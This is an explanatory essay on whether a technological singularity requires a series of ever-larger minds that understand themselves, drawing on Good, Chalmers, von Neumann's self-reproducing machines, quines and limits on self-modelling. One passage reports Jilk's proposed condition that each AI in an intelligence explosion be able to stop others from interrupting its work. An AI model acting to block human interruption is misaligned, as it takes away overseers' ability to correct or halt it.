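# Does a technological singularity require a chain of ever-larger minds that understand themselves?

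## What does the claim say, and who makes it?

A technological singularity is a hypothesised period in which greater-than-human intelligence drives technology forward too fast for people to follow or control. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge did most to popularise the term, especially in a 1993 article. The University of Sydney's *Experts say we are not yet in the AI singularity* (2026) identifies two features of Vinge's definition: machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, and the machines repeatedly improve themselves. Some writers use the word more loosely, for any radical change caused by new technology. The dispute here is about the self-improvement, and how much a mind would have to know about itself to carry it out.

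### Good's argument

The usual account of how machines might reach that point comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture for IBM, Good (1959) imagined a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that was good enough to design a better one. Good expected an "explosion" to follow, with machines taking over all the problems of science and technology. Good also guessed that no mechanical brain would be much use until it was near some critical size, so the world would pass quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many.

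Good (1965) turned the remark into an argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The AI researchers Loosemore and Goertzel (2011) quote the key passage in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion.

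The argument has a small gap, because a machine that is better than people at design might not be able to design something better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers (2016) closes this gap in *The Singularity* by starting from a machine that people have built, and which people are therefore able to design. If that machine is a better designer than people, it can produce something more intelligent than anything people could produce, and so more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to the new machine, so a sequence of ever more intelligent machines follows, provided that each machine does what it is capable of.

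Recursive self-improvement is the general name for this sort of process, in which a system improves itself or its successor in a way that also raises the ability to make further improvements. The successor can be a new system or a changed version of the old one. A compiler, which is a program that translates other programs into machine code, can make itself faster by processing its own source code, but this is not recursive self-improvement. Repeating the operation gains nothing, because the compiler runs faster but translates no better than before.

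Neither Good, in his 1965 argument, nor Chalmers, in his version of it, mentions self-understanding. Both rely on the ability to design without specifying what that ability consists of. Good (1962) was more specific in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He proposed to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton, educate it, "teach it its own construction", and then ask it to design "a far more economical and larger machine". This plan includes both self-knowledge and a larger successor, but Good did not say that it could work only this way.

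### The premises

Some people claim that a technological singularity requires a succession of minds, each of which understands itself and a larger successor. Their view, which this report calls the chain claim, has four premises.

1. Improving a mind requires understanding it.
2. Understanding a mind requires a complete model of it, held inside the one who understands.
3. A more intelligent successor is larger than the mind that designed it.
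4. A singularity needs many such steps.

The first three are supposed to imply that each mind in the series must contain something bigger than itself. Sceptics add that nothing can do this and conclude that the series is impossible.

The derivation has a small gap even if its premises are accepted. Taken literally, premise 1 requires a mind to understand what it is about to improve, which is its current self. That requires a complete self-model, a representation inside the system of its own structure and behaviour, but nothing larger. Something larger is required only if the premise also means that a designer must understand the finished successor before building it. People who press the objection tend to switch between these two requirements, though a mind might meet one and fail the other.

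Premise 4 is vague about how many steps count as "many". Loosemore and Goertzel set the threshold at a machine with 100 to 1,000 times human intelligence, though they admit that no precise measure of general intelligence extends beyond the human range. If each successor doubled the ability of the last, seven to ten successors would be enough to reach it. They would accept even a century-long climb as an explosion "of sorts". Others care more about the pace. The important quantity in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical treatment of AI systems that help with AI research, is the generation time, which is how long a system takes to produce its successor. Growth can head towards infinity at a definite date only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero.

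### What "contain" and "larger" mean

The argument is persuasive mainly because it brings to mind a box that holds a bigger box. Whether that comparison is accurate depends on what two words mean.

One mind might contain another as a physical part, as a brain contains a cerebellum. In this sense the sceptic is plainly right, because no part of a finite object has more pieces than the whole. But designers don't need to physically contain what they design, just as an architect doesn't need to contain a house to design one.

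A mind might instead contain a stored description from which someone could build the thing described. Descriptions can be far smaller than what they describe. The instruction "write a one followed by a zero, a billion times over" fits on one line, but its output would fill a library. The natural measure is description length, also known as Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces the object.

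Or a mind might grasp only the principles by which it works. Friedrich Hayek, an economist who also worked on the theory of mind, allowed for this and called it "explanation of the principle". According to *Beyond Complexity* (2011), he thought this was the only kind of explanation possible for complex phenomena. A commenter in the forum thread *Ask LW o self aware systems* gives the example of a gas. Nobody can follow every particle in it, but the gas laws relate its pressure, volume and temperature in a line of algebra, and most people would say that those laws show more understanding than a full simulation would. As the commenter says, whether brains obey any such laws is an open question.

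"Larger" can also mean three things. A successor may have more parts, such as neurons, chips or memory. It may have a greater description length, meaning that its shortest specification is longer. Or it may have greater ability, which is what people usually care about. A successor can be larger in one sense but not another. For example, a trillion identical components wired in a regular pattern make a machine with many parts and a short description, and a better algorithm can be shorter than the one it replaces.

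The four premises draw on different senses, and each is easiest to believe in a sense that does the sceptic no good.

| Premise | Reading that is easy to accept | Reading that the impossibility argument needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Improvement requires understanding | The designer grasps some principles and can recognise an improvement | The designer has a complete model of the present mind and of its successor |
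| 2. Understanding requires a complete inner model | The model covers whatever matters for the job | The model is a stored description that omits nothing, with no help from notes or tools |
| 3. A more intelligent successor is larger | It has greater ability, which is true by definition | It has a description too long for the designer to hold |
| 4. A singularity needs many steps | Improvements of any kind accumulate | Each step is a redesign into a larger mind |

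Premise 3 needs more than a greater description length to hold, as an example shows. Take a computer whose hardware and software together need a billion bits to specify, and give it a trillion bits of blank memory. The blank memory adds almost nothing to the description, since "a trillion zeros" is a short phrase. If the computer's successor needs ten billion bits, it is ten times larger than its designer in description length, yet its specification fills only one hundredth of the designer's memory. Where the additional nine billion bits would come from is a separate question. The box picture applies only if the designer's memory is so packed with irreducible detail that the designer's shortest description is about as long as its memory capacity, and if the designer has nowhere else to write. Another commenter in *Ask LW o self aware systems* points out that people break the last condition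 whenever they use pen and paper to solve a problem that they could not hold in their heads.

"Understand" also needs defining, though the argument does not require it to mean conscious awareness. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) observe that a machine need not be conscious to reshape the world intelligently, and offer chess programs as a small example of goal-directed behaviour without consciousness. For automata, Good proposed that to understand a class of stimuli is to symbolise, code or classify it adequately. This requires far less than a complete model of any member of the class. Good contrasted understanding with merely behaving correctly, and recalled one of the best breast-stroke swimmers at school, who was exceptionally intelligent but quite unable to put the stroke into words.

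### Who makes the claim

The chain claim has no standard statement. It appears in essays and forum exchanges, usually with only one or two premises stated and the rest left implicit. The best-known related argument is probably in Chiang's New Yorker essay *Why computers won't make themselves smarter*, which is sceptical of recursive self-improvement.

The oldest piece is the limit on self-understanding, which people stated before anyone worried about an intelligence explosion. In *The Sensory Order* (1952), in a line that the blog post *but our brain can’t understand the picture* (2020) reproduces, Hayek wrote that "an apparatus of classification cannot explain anything more complex than itself". Hayek thought it a contradiction for a mind to explain itself, and saw there a general case of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, the result that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic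 leaves some true statements unproved. Weimer (2020) traces a related thought to the mathematician John von Neumann. A model of a simple system helps because it is simpler than the system. For a highly complex system, von Neumann conjectured, the simplest adequate model is at least as complex as the thing itself, and the human visual system may be its own simplest model. (Von Neumann also thought that machines above some threshold of complexity could build machines more complex than themselves, which points the other way.)

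This is respectable support for premise 2, but the conjecture concerns only models that specify all the particulars. Hayek and Weimer both say that even when we can't specify those, we can still know the abstract rules that a complex system follows. An engineer may be able to use that knowledge to improve a mind.

Terren Suydam explicitly linked self-understanding to the singularity in a July 2019 discussion on an internet mailing list. Suydam wrote that one can never completely understand one's own mind, because "it would take a bigger mind than one has to do so", and called this the best argument against scenarios in which AIs rewrite their own code to ever greater effect. Brent Meeker replied that a mind can become more intelligent by learning more facts, knowing more mathematics or using faster algorithms, even if it cannot model itself. Suydam agreed, but said the scenario at issue was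 an AI that modifies its source code, gets smarter, and uses the gain to modify the code again. Suydam then made a weaker objection, that an AI would have to work with incomplete models of its own cognition. It might still improve itself, but always with some uncertainty, which Suydam thought made a sudden runaway less likely.

The retreat is sensible, but it turns a proof that the chain cannot run into an estimate of how often its links will fail. Meeker's reply also has a limit, since new facts and faster algorithms may stop producing improvements, and further progress would then require something like a redesign.

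The closest thing to a full nested series of minds appears in *Ask LW o self aware systems*, where it is meant as a rebuttal. The original poster's friend had argued that no physical system can understand itself, because it would have to use its own resources to do so. The reply was to imagine attaching a much larger "co-brain" that consciously perceives everything the original brain does. The combined system does not yet understand the co-brain, so one adds a co-co-brain, and so on without end. This series differs from the singularity in Good's sequence because each new mind understands the smaller one before it, whereas Good's designer has to produce the larger one after it. The proposal also doesn't explain who builds the co-brain. Several commenters instead attacked the premises, and one remarked that nobody needs a full understanding of Microsoft Windows to write an operating system.

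Believers in an intelligence explosion also use the first premise. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, stated a mild version of it in 1966, in a passage reprinted in Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*. Minsky wrote that to improve itself substantially, a program would need "at least a rudimentary understanding of its own problem-solving process" and some ability to recognise an improvement when it found one. He saw no inherent reason a machine could not have both. The programs of the day could improve only programs much simpler than themselves.

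Loosemore and Goertzel go much further. They say an explosion has "one absolute prerequisite", which is that an artificial general intelligence, or AGI, must become smart enough to understand its own design. They expect an AGI to meet this prerequisite almost by definition. It would have all the forms of intelligence that people have, and by the time one exists, at least some people will understand AGI design, so an AGI could understand it too. An AGI that is a competent household servant might still be useless in a laboratory, so on their account the explosion starts when a well-qualified AGI begins work at an AGI research laboratory.

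Suydam treats the premise as an obstacle, while Loosemore and Goertzel treat it as an entry requirement. They disagree because they mean different things by it. Suydam means a complete model of a mind, whereas Loosemore and Goertzel mean what a good engineer knows about a design, and their argument doesn't require this knowledge to be complete. The argument is weak where it assumes that the human builders understand what they have built. Good had already noted that a machine trained by reinforcement (reward and correction) is liable to make decisions whose logic its designers don't fully understand. In that case the builders may know how the machine learns without knowing what it has learned, and an AGI that merely matched them would know no more than they do.

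Their prerequisite may also be less absolute than they claim. The same essay distinguishes a machine that thinks better from one that thinks the same way faster, and treats faster hardware as the more mundane and reliable route. A machine of human ability that ran a thousand times faster would reach their mark of 1,000 times human intelligence with its design unchanged. Building it would require an understanding of chips, but no deeper understanding of the mind running on them.

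Other proponents describe a chain but do not list self-understanding as a condition. Jilk (2017), in *Conceptual-Linguistic Superintelligence*, treats an intelligence explosion as a sequence of participants, with humans as the first predecessor, and sets two necessary conditions for each artificial participant. It must aim to build something more intelligent and be able to do so without human help, and it must be able to stop others from interrupting the work. Jilk argues that the participants would also need a faculty for concepts and language much like the human one, because a system that could not use what people have written would have to rediscover a large part of physics and engineering before it could build its successor.

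## Can a system hold a complete model of itself?

The simplest argument against a complete self-model is based on counting. One bit of memory has two states, so a machine with 8 bits has 2⁸ = 256 possible states and a machine with 9 bits has 512. To track another machine, a model needs a different pattern for each state that machine could be in. The 8-bit machine has only 256 patterns, so in any model it holds of the 9-bit machine, at least two of the 512 states must share a pattern and cannot be distinguished.

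An 8-bit system has 256 states, exactly enough to match its own, but only in the sense that any country is a full-size map of itself. If one bit is used for anything else, such as recording a result, 7 bits remain for the model. Those 7 bits have only 128 patterns, so each pattern must represent two of the system's states on average.

This holds for any finite machine, however it is programmed, but it only rules out a model that covers every state the machine might be in. An 8-bit machine can still hold a short code for one particular state of a much larger machine, such as "all zeros". A complete self-model might cover the system's design (for a program, its source code), its current state, or its future behaviour. The counting argument is about the current state, so design and behaviour need separate treatment.

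Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, argues that complete self-modelling leads to a regress. A system needs all of its memory to model itself, which leaves no room to record what it learns from the model. Extra memory doesn't help, on this view, because any memory the system can write to becomes part of the system, so the model has to cover it too. Yampolskiy adds a looser worry, the "Munchausen obstacle". A squirrel cannot understand how a squirrel's brain works, and perhaps the same is true at every level of intelligence. Yampolskiy also suggests that a system that can at first analyse itself completely might lose that ability as it improves, if its complexity grows faster than its understanding, but gives no estimate of how likely this is.

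Despite the memory regress, a system can hold a full description of its own state in some special states, though not in all of them. Suppose a machine with 1,000 bits copies all of them into a 1,000-bit notebook. Machine and notebook together have 2,000 bits, but the two halves are identical, so the notebook's contents plus the phrase "and the same again" describe the whole. This works only while the halves match. They match in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of the 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible joint states, and the notebook is out of date once the machine takes its next step.

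At the end of the nineteenth century, the American philosopher Josiah Royce described a similar regress in *The One, the Many, and the Infinite*. He imagined levelling a patch of English ground and drawing a perfect map of England on it. Because the map is now part of England's surface, it has to show itself, and the map on the map has to show itself too, without end. If the series had a last map, the mapmaker would have failed. Royce granted that nobody could build such a thing, and physical size would soon stop the attempt. England is roughly 600 kilometres from north to south, so at a scale of 1 to 1,000 the first map would be 600 metres long and the second 60 centimetres. The fifth would be less than a nanometre long, or a few atoms.

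Royce connected the map with the mathematician Richard Dedekind's definition of infinity rather than concluding that self-representation is absurd. On this definition, a collection is infinite if its members can be paired one to one with the members of just part of it. The whole numbers are infinite in this sense because pairing each with its double matches them all with the even numbers. No finite collection can be matched with part of itself this way, which is the general form of the counting argument. Royce thought that a self "in its complete expression" would be infinite in this sense, though he excluded our moment-to-moment mental life.

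Brains and computers are finite, so they cannot contain a model of the kind Royce described, with one element for every element of the original. But he also observed that the endless series of maps follows from a single plan, to draw a precise map of England within England. Anyone who understands this plan knows what every map in the series looks like, so a finite description, only a sentence long, can specify an infinite structure.

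### What Breuer and Wolpert proved

Work in the foundations of physics makes the limit on self-knowledge more exact. Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, showed that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. This holds for both classical and quantum systems, whether they evolve deterministically or by chance.

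Mayburov (2008) sets out the reasoning in *Quantum Information and Wave Function Collapse*, and it is close to the counting argument. Whatever the observer learns must show up in the observer's own state. If two states of the whole system leave the observer in the same state, the observer cannot tell them apart, and at least one such pair always exists. Mayburov calls the classical case obvious because the observer, as part of the system, has fewer degrees of freedom (independent ways to vary) than the whole. The quantum case needs an extra assumption about how the state of the whole determines the observer's state. Mayburov also disputes what Breuer inferred from the quantum case about the collapse of quantum states, but this doesn't affect the classical result.

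Breuer's theorem assumes that the system contains more than the observer, and it concerns whether the observer can distinguish every state of that system. An observer might still identify many states correctly, or pick out every feature that matters for a particular task. For example, a neurologist can learn something about their own brain from a scan.

Aerts, in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, proves a related limit that applies even when an observer observes only itself. Such an observer may be able to perfectly detect some feature of its own state, meaning that it gets the right answer in every state it could be in, but it cannot perfectly detect whether it has this ability. There is therefore always some fact about its own state that it cannot observe perfectly, though it can still be right about many of its own properties with high probability.

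Self-inspection also poses a practical problem. Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, points out that an observer inside a system has to interact with whatever it inspects, which alters both. In a digital computer, reading a bit leaves it more or less unchanged, but recording the result changes the memory somewhere else.

*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) covers prediction, observation and memory. Wolpert defines an inference device by its setup, which includes the question it has to answer and any starting information, and its conclusion, which is a yes or a no. The device infers a quantity if, for each value the quantity could have, there is some setup for which the device correctly answers "does it have this value?" in every possible history of the universe consistent with that setup.

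No device can infer its own conclusion. To do so, it would need a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "is your answer no?" Answering yes would be wrong because its answer isn't no, and answering no would be wrong because its answer is no. This holds however much time or computing power the device has, and even if someone loads the right answer into it beforehand. The result doesn't depend on chaos or quantum uncertainty. Wolpert concludes that Laplace was wrong, in a limited sense, to think that someone who knew enough about the present of a clockwork universe could predict its future without error.

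Another theorem, about pairs of devices, bears more directly on a designer and its successor. In Wolpert's terms, one device strongly infers another if it can force the other into any setup and be certain of matching, or of contradicting, the other's conclusion. No two devices can strongly infer each other, a result that *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) restates. If devices A and B could, B would have a setup in which it always contradicts A. But A could force B into that setup while being certain to agree with B, and these guarantees conflict.

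So if a successor can strongly infer its designer, the designer cannot strongly infer the successor. This is probably the closest the theorems come to the sceptic's picture of a small mind that cannot contain a larger one. But strong inference requires certainty for every setup of the other device, which is much more than a designer needs. Two laptops can also each run an emulator of the other's model without violating the theorem. An emulator reproduces the design but doesn't guarantee a correct prediction of what the other physical laptop will display, especially if that laptop is programmed to contradict the first. Wolpert remarks that these limits are often irrelevant in practice, because people usually want answers to particular questions, and for any single quantity, some possible device can infer it.

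### The endless ladder

*Ask LW* proposes to escape such limits by adding co-brains, new layers of brain that each watch the one before. The author calls a system with *n* of these levels "n-self-aware", and argues that any system like a brain is "ω-self-aware" because the levels can continue indefinitely. Here ω (omega) is the first infinite number in the counting order.

The author says only that the co-brain must be "much larger" than the brain. Suppose that each layer is ten times the size of the last. The brain is 1 unit, the co-brain 10 and the third layer 100, for a total of 111. Nothing watches the third layer, which is about 90% of the total. Adding a fourth layer brings the total to 1,111, of which 1,000 units, still about 90%, are unwatched. A smaller ratio between layers would reduce the unwatched share. If each layer were twice the size of the last, the share would settle at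 about half. If all the layers were the same size, it would be a tenth in a stack of ten and a hundredth in a stack of a hundred. It would never reach zero, because nothing watches the top layer.

The author replies that the ladder has no top, and that denying it full self-understanding would be like denying that we understand the natural numbers because we haven't written them all down. This is partly right. Every layer in an infinite ladder has a watcher, and Dedekind's definition shows why that involves no contradiction, since the layers from the second upwards pair off one to one with all the layers. But no layer watches the whole ladder, because even one that watched everything beneath it would miss itself and everything above. If each layer is ten times the size of the one below, any ladder that could actually be built leaves about 90% of itself unwatched, however tall it is.

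Aerts notes the same difficulty with observers. A second observer could check whether the first observes perfectly, but the second would face the same question about itself.

The comparison with numbers suggests that the ladder is unnecessary. People understand the natural numbers through a rule, to start at zero and keep adding one, without needing an infinite list or even a long one. Someone who knew the rule for constructing each co-brain from the one below would understand the ladder in the same sense, and could write the rule down without building anything. The author comes close to saying this by assuming that the structures at each level work in the same way as those at the level before. But by that standard, a brain that knew the rules of its own operation would already understand itself and would not need the co-brains.

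One commenter suggested replacing the endless recursion with a co-brain that works as a quine. The author answered that this should work.

### A program that contains its own code

A quine is a program that prints its own full source code without reading it from outside. This one is in the programming language Python:

```python
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template, a piece of text with a blank in it, under the name `s`. The blank is `%r`, which inserts something in quotation marks. The symbol `\n` starts a new line, and `%%` produces a single percent sign. The second line fills the blank with the template itself and prints the result. The output therefore begins with `s = ` and the template in quotation marks, which together reproduce the first line. The rest of the output, after the line break, is `print(s % s)`, which reproduces the second line.

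The template is 20 characters long and the program 40, counting each line break as one. Royce's series never starts, because the template contains a blank instead of a copy of itself. The program uses the template twice, first as the form to fill in and then as the text that fills the blank. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, point out that von Neumann's self-reproducing machine has the same two parts, a stored description and a mechanism that acts on it. Any new function has to appear in both parts, so the program grows about twice as fast as it otherwise would.

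The trick also works for long programs, which follows from the logician Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem. For any mechanical procedure that converts programs into programs and always finishes, there is a program that behaves exactly like its own converted version. In symbols, for every such procedure *f* there is a program *e* with φₑ ≃ φ_f(e), where φₑ is what program *e* computes and ≃ means that both sides give the same output for the same input. If *f* converts each program into one that prints the original's text, the theorem yields a quine. More generally, a programmer can write a program of any length as if it already had access to its complete source code.

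So the general claim that nothing can fully describe itself is false, because a system can contain a complete description of its own design. But a quine understands nothing. It reproduces every character of its code and can't answer a single question about it. The commenter who brought up quines in *Ask LW* asked how the original poster's friend distinguished understanding something from being able to specify it fully. There must be a difference, because a two-line program can do the second without the first. This counts against premise 2, that understanding a mind requires a complete inner model of it. A complete model of the design is easy to have but isn't enough for understanding. Programmers also understand and repair their programs without a complete model of the current state, which is impossible in general.

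Source code determines how a program will run, but it isn't a record of the program running. That record would include every value in memory at each moment, including the memory that holds the record, so the counting argument applies again. Speed is a problem too. Zhang and colleagues describe a program, which they take from a textbook by Nigel Cutland, that simulates its own source code for at most *T* steps. Kleene's theorem guarantees that such a program exists. The cap on the number of steps is essential, because the theorem covers only procedures that always finish, and a simulation without a cap might run forever. (They go on to conjecture that sustained self-improvement requires this ability.)

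Suppose that the program needs ten steps to simulate one of its own. After 1,000 steps, it has reproduced its first 100. In those 100 steps, the simulated program reproduced its own first 10, and in those 10, the program simulated inside it reproduced one. The nesting stops after three levels, so there is no infinite regress. But the simulation falls further behind as it runs, from 900 steps behind at step 1,000 to 9,000 behind at step 10,000.

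A better method might close the gap in particular cases. If a program only prints the letter A once a second, a short look at the code is enough to predict what it will print next year. No method can work for every program, because someone could write a program that uses the method to predict its own answer and then gives the opposite one. Yampolskiy's remark that an agent "cannot predict what it will think without thinking it first" is right about a system whose workings allow no shortcut. He says this may be true of self-improving software. It might also be true of only some parts of a mind.

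### Storage and time

An engineer can examine a running program by pausing it, copying its memory to a disk and studying the copy. A one-terabyte disk can hold about sixty complete snapshots of a machine with 16 gigabytes of working memory. The machine could also examine itself this way, with one program saving another's state and then reading it back a gigabyte at a time. Each snapshot is a complete copy of the working memory at a past moment, but it leaves out the disk.

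A designer who wants to improve a mind needs a model of that mind as it was when the work began. The model doesn't have to include the disk that holds it or the process of reading it. Yampolskiy would object that the disk is now part of the system, which is true if the aim is to model everything the system uses at every moment.

Outside storage also removes the difficulty with larger machines. Suppose the 8-bit machine has a long paper tape that it can read and write one square at a time. Nine marks on the tape can record the state of the 9-bit machine, and a million marks can record the state of a million-bit machine. A control unit of modest fixed size can then update the marks one by one according to the larger machine's rules. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that a single machine of this kind, given enough tape, can carry out any computation that any other such machine can, even if the other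 machine's controls are far more complicated.

A smaller machine may take a long time to simulate a larger one. If each step of the larger machine takes a million steps to simulate, and both machines run at the same speed, then simulating one second of the larger machine takes more than eleven days. That is too slow to follow the larger machine in real time, but it may be acceptable in a design project. One commenter in *Ask LW* made a similar point about people, saying that nobody could emulate a perfect copy of themselves unaided, but that it might be possible with enough computer hardware.

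Breuer's and Wolpert's theorems still apply to the machine and its tape taken together, so the combined system cannot distinguish all of its own states or infallibly predict all of its own answers. A more practical problem is that working in pieces helps only if the pieces make sense separately. People write software in modules largely because they couldn't keep track of it otherwise, but a brain or a trained neural network may not divide up so neatly. If everything in a mind depended on everything else, and no summary captured the pattern, a designer could store all of it and simulate it slowly without knowing which part to change.

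## Can a machine build something more complex than itself?

A small machine with enough tape can simulate a larger one, but simulating a machine is not the same as building it. According to an old intuition, a maker must be more complicated than whatever it makes. Von Neumann explained the intuition's appeal in a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. If machine A can build machine B, then A must contain a complete description of B, along with equipment to read the description and carry out the work. So A seems to contain everything in B and more, and each generation should be simpler than the last.

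Living things contradict the idea that something can only make things simpler than itself. Organisms have offspring as complex as themselves, and over long periods evolution has produced complex organisms from simple ones. In lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, von Neumann said that anyone can adopt either point of view within a minute, and that the two make opposite conclusions seem obvious.

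The *Theoretical Background* section of a 1980 NASA study of self-replicating machines responds to two arguments that machines cannot reproduce. The first, "necessary degeneracy," states as a law the intuition that machines can make only machines less complex than themselves. For example, an assembly line can make a car, but no number of cars can make an assembly line. The second is an infinite regress. To copy itself, a machine needs a description of itself, but that description is part of the machine, so it must include a description of the description, and so on, just as Royce's map of England, drawn on the ground in England, must include a map of itself. The study also mentions an argument similar to the chain claim, that a machine would have to comprehend itself to reproduce, which is impossible because a part cannot comprehend the whole.

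### The constructor and its tape

Von Neumann imagined a machine floating in a reservoir with an unlimited supply of about a dozen kinds of simple parts, including girders, switches, "muscles" that contract, and tools that weld parts together or cut them apart. The choice of parts matters because reproduction is trivial if the parts are nearly complete machines, as in the NASA team's example of a robot that only has to insert a fuse into another, otherwise finished robot. If the parts are single atoms, though, questions of physics and chemistry obscure the problem.

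The machine has three working units:

- The constructor, A, reads a description of any machine and builds that machine from the floating parts.
- The copier, B, duplicates any description without interpreting it.
- The controller, C, switches the other two on and off in the right order.

The descriptions are stored on a chain of parts that serves as a tape. φ(X) is the tape that describes machine X. Reproduction starts with the machine A + B + C holding the tape φ(A + B + C), and goes as follows.

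1. C switches on A, which reads the tape as instructions and builds a second A + B + C, with no tape in it.
2. C switches on B, which copies the tape symbol by symbol.
3. C puts the copy into the new machine and releases it.

There are now two machines, each with a full tape. The tape describes only A + B + C, not itself, so there is no infinite regress. The new machine gets its tape by copying, which doesn't require a description of it. The tape is used once as instructions and once as data to copy, and a quine uses its template in the same two ways. Von Neumann also pointed out that the argument isn't circular, because he had defined A and B to work for any machine before applying them to themselves.

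A tape is easier for the machine to copy than its own body, because a tape is a single line. The parts of a body connect in every direction, so it is hard to keep track of which ones have already been copied.

Later researchers found that a machine doesn't need to start with a full description of itself. The NASA study describes a result by Thatcher, in which a machine's wiring produces a description of the rest of the machine, and the machine works out the wiring from that description. In a scheme by Laing, the machine builds a small analyser that crawls over it, identifies each component and reports back. A part can therefore inspect the whole bit by bit without ever taking it all in at once. The NASA study also notes that von Neumann's machine follows its instructions without understanding what it is doing, so a machine can reproduce itself if it has a usable description, whether or not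 it understands that description.

### Offspring that do more than their parents

So far the offspring only equals its parent. To make it do more, we can add any other device D, such as a calculator, by giving the original machine the tape φ(A + B + C + D). The constructor then builds A + B + C + D, and the copier gives the new machine a copy of the tape. Unlike its parent, the offspring has a calculator, and so will all its descendants. If A + B + C has a million parts and D has 100,000, the offspring's body is 10% larger than its parent's.

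This refutes necessary degeneracy for bodies, whether complexity means the number of parts or the range of things a machine can do. The result is weaker if the tape counts as part of the parent, because von Neumann granted that, on any reasonable view, a complete description of a machine is as complex as the machine. The parent already contained a description of the calculator, which somebody had to write. His constructor shows that a machine can build a larger successor, but the singularity argument requires a machine that can design one.

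Von Neumann did suggest that new designs could arise without a designer, through random changes to the tape. A change to the description of A, B or C will usually leave the offspring unable to reproduce, but a change to the description of D gives the offspring a different device, D′, which it passes on. Most of these changes would presumably make the device worse, but a few might improve it, and selection could preserve those. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter in a history of self-reproducing machines, quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson's view that evolution has worked this way. Organisms became more complex by extending their genetic instructions, without needing a redesign of the basic biochemical machinery that reads them.

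### The critical size

Von Neumann concluded that machines below some critical size can build only simpler machines. Above that size, building "if properly arranged, can become explosive", with each machine producing others more complex and more capable than itself. He guessed that the threshold was in the millions of parts but admitted he had no good estimate.

The threshold is hard to test because von Neumann never said exactly what he was measuring. He called "complication" a "vague, unscientific, and imperfect" concept. Roughly, he meant the ability to do difficult and involved things, so an object with many parts might have very little of it. He thought a proper definition would have to wait until people had studied some critical examples, as had happened with energy and entropy. Later he listed evolution among the main questions for his theory and said it needed a clearer formulation,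 especially of what "efficiency" means. He died in 1957 without supplying one, though the logician John Myhill later gave one precise sense in which machines can improve on the machines that built them.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes to measure the threshold by the length of the shortest description of any self-reproducing machine. This measure is exact, but it seems to capture the wrong thing. A quine, which is a program that prints its own source code, can be very short because the programming language supplies the rest of what it needs. The length of the shortest description therefore depends heavily on what the machine's surroundings provide. A machine that can copy itself may also have no ability to improve.

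Barry McMullin (2000), in *John von Neumann and the Evolutionary Growth of Complexity*, argues that von Neumann's real subject was the growth of complexity, with self-reproduction only a means to it. On this reading, von Neumann showed that self-reproducing machines exist at many levels of complexity and that mutations connect the simpler ones to the more complex. That makes growth possible, but it doesn't mean that a population of such machines would grow more complex. *From Idea to Reality* gives a reason for doubt: the basic machine cannot maintain itself and would be easily damaged. Von Neumann completed a detailed design only for a version on a grid of squares. One machine with its tape needs about 200,000 squares, and nobody ran even a simplified version on a computer until 1995.

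### The bootstrap fallacy

The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall asked in *Self-improving AI* (2007) whether learning has a threshold like von Neumann's. Many AI researchers at the time called it a "bootstrap fallacy" to believe that a learning machine could keep improving itself without limit. They could point to decades of failures. The best known were Douglas Lenat's programs AM and Eurisko, which came up with new concepts and rules of thumb and seemed to work well for a while, but then stopped making progress.

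Hall gives two further arguments on the sceptics' side. The first is that chimpanzees can learn but will never create a chimpanzee-level AI, and people may have a similar limit. The second is that a learner has to favour some hypotheses over others before it sees any evidence. A strong bias makes learning fast but narrow, and a weak one makes it too slow for sizeable problems, so perhaps no usable learner is fully general.

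Hall replies that evolution faced the same difficulty as AM. Evolution searches among possible structures, and each structure it builds enlarges the space left to search, so it should have stalled at single-celled life. It didn't, which suggests that some technique keeps the search manageable. Hall finds science the most compelling example. An individual scientist may be stuck with an unhelpful bias, but a community can try many biases and eventually find one that suits the problem. Hall concludes that unlimited learning is possible and that the scientific community is probably an example of it.

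I would call this good evidence against a low ceiling and weak evidence that there is no ceiling at all.

A few centuries of progress are too short a record to settle that. The sceptics' evidence is also limited, because it comes from programs written before 2007 and run on computers far less powerful than today's.

In *Singularity, part 5*, a Foresight Institute essay for general readers, Hall adds that science improves through its growing stock of knowledge. A scientist's IQ stays much the same for life, while instruments, methods and theories accumulate and make everyone more effective. Von Neumann's machines are similarly divided into a fixed constructor and a tape that can grow. Hall therefore expected self-improving AI to resemble a faster scientific community. It would take off only once there was a community of AIs at the level of research scientists, and more slowly than many people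 feared.

### The description-length bound

Von Neumann lacked an exact measure of complication, and description length, usually written K, looks like a natural candidate. It also seems to revive the old intuition as a theorem. Take a closed, deterministic system, meaning one that receives nothing from outside and whose present state fixes its next state. Then

K(state at time t) ≤ K(initial state) + K(t) + c.

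The term on the left is the description length of the system's state after t steps. K(initial state) is the description length of its initial state, and K(t) is the number of bits needed to specify t. The constant c covers the rule that moves the system from one state to the next and a few lines of code to apply it. "Start here, apply this rule, and stop after t steps" is a complete description of the later state, so the shortest description can't be longer than that. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil, 2016) gives the rule its own term, but the reasoning is the same.

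K(t) grows extremely slowly with the number of steps, t. A computer running at a billion steps a second for a billion years takes about 3 × 10²⁵ steps, and that number fits in 85 bits, plus a few to mark where it ends. If the computer's own program determines when it stops, even these bits aren't needed, because the program already determines t.

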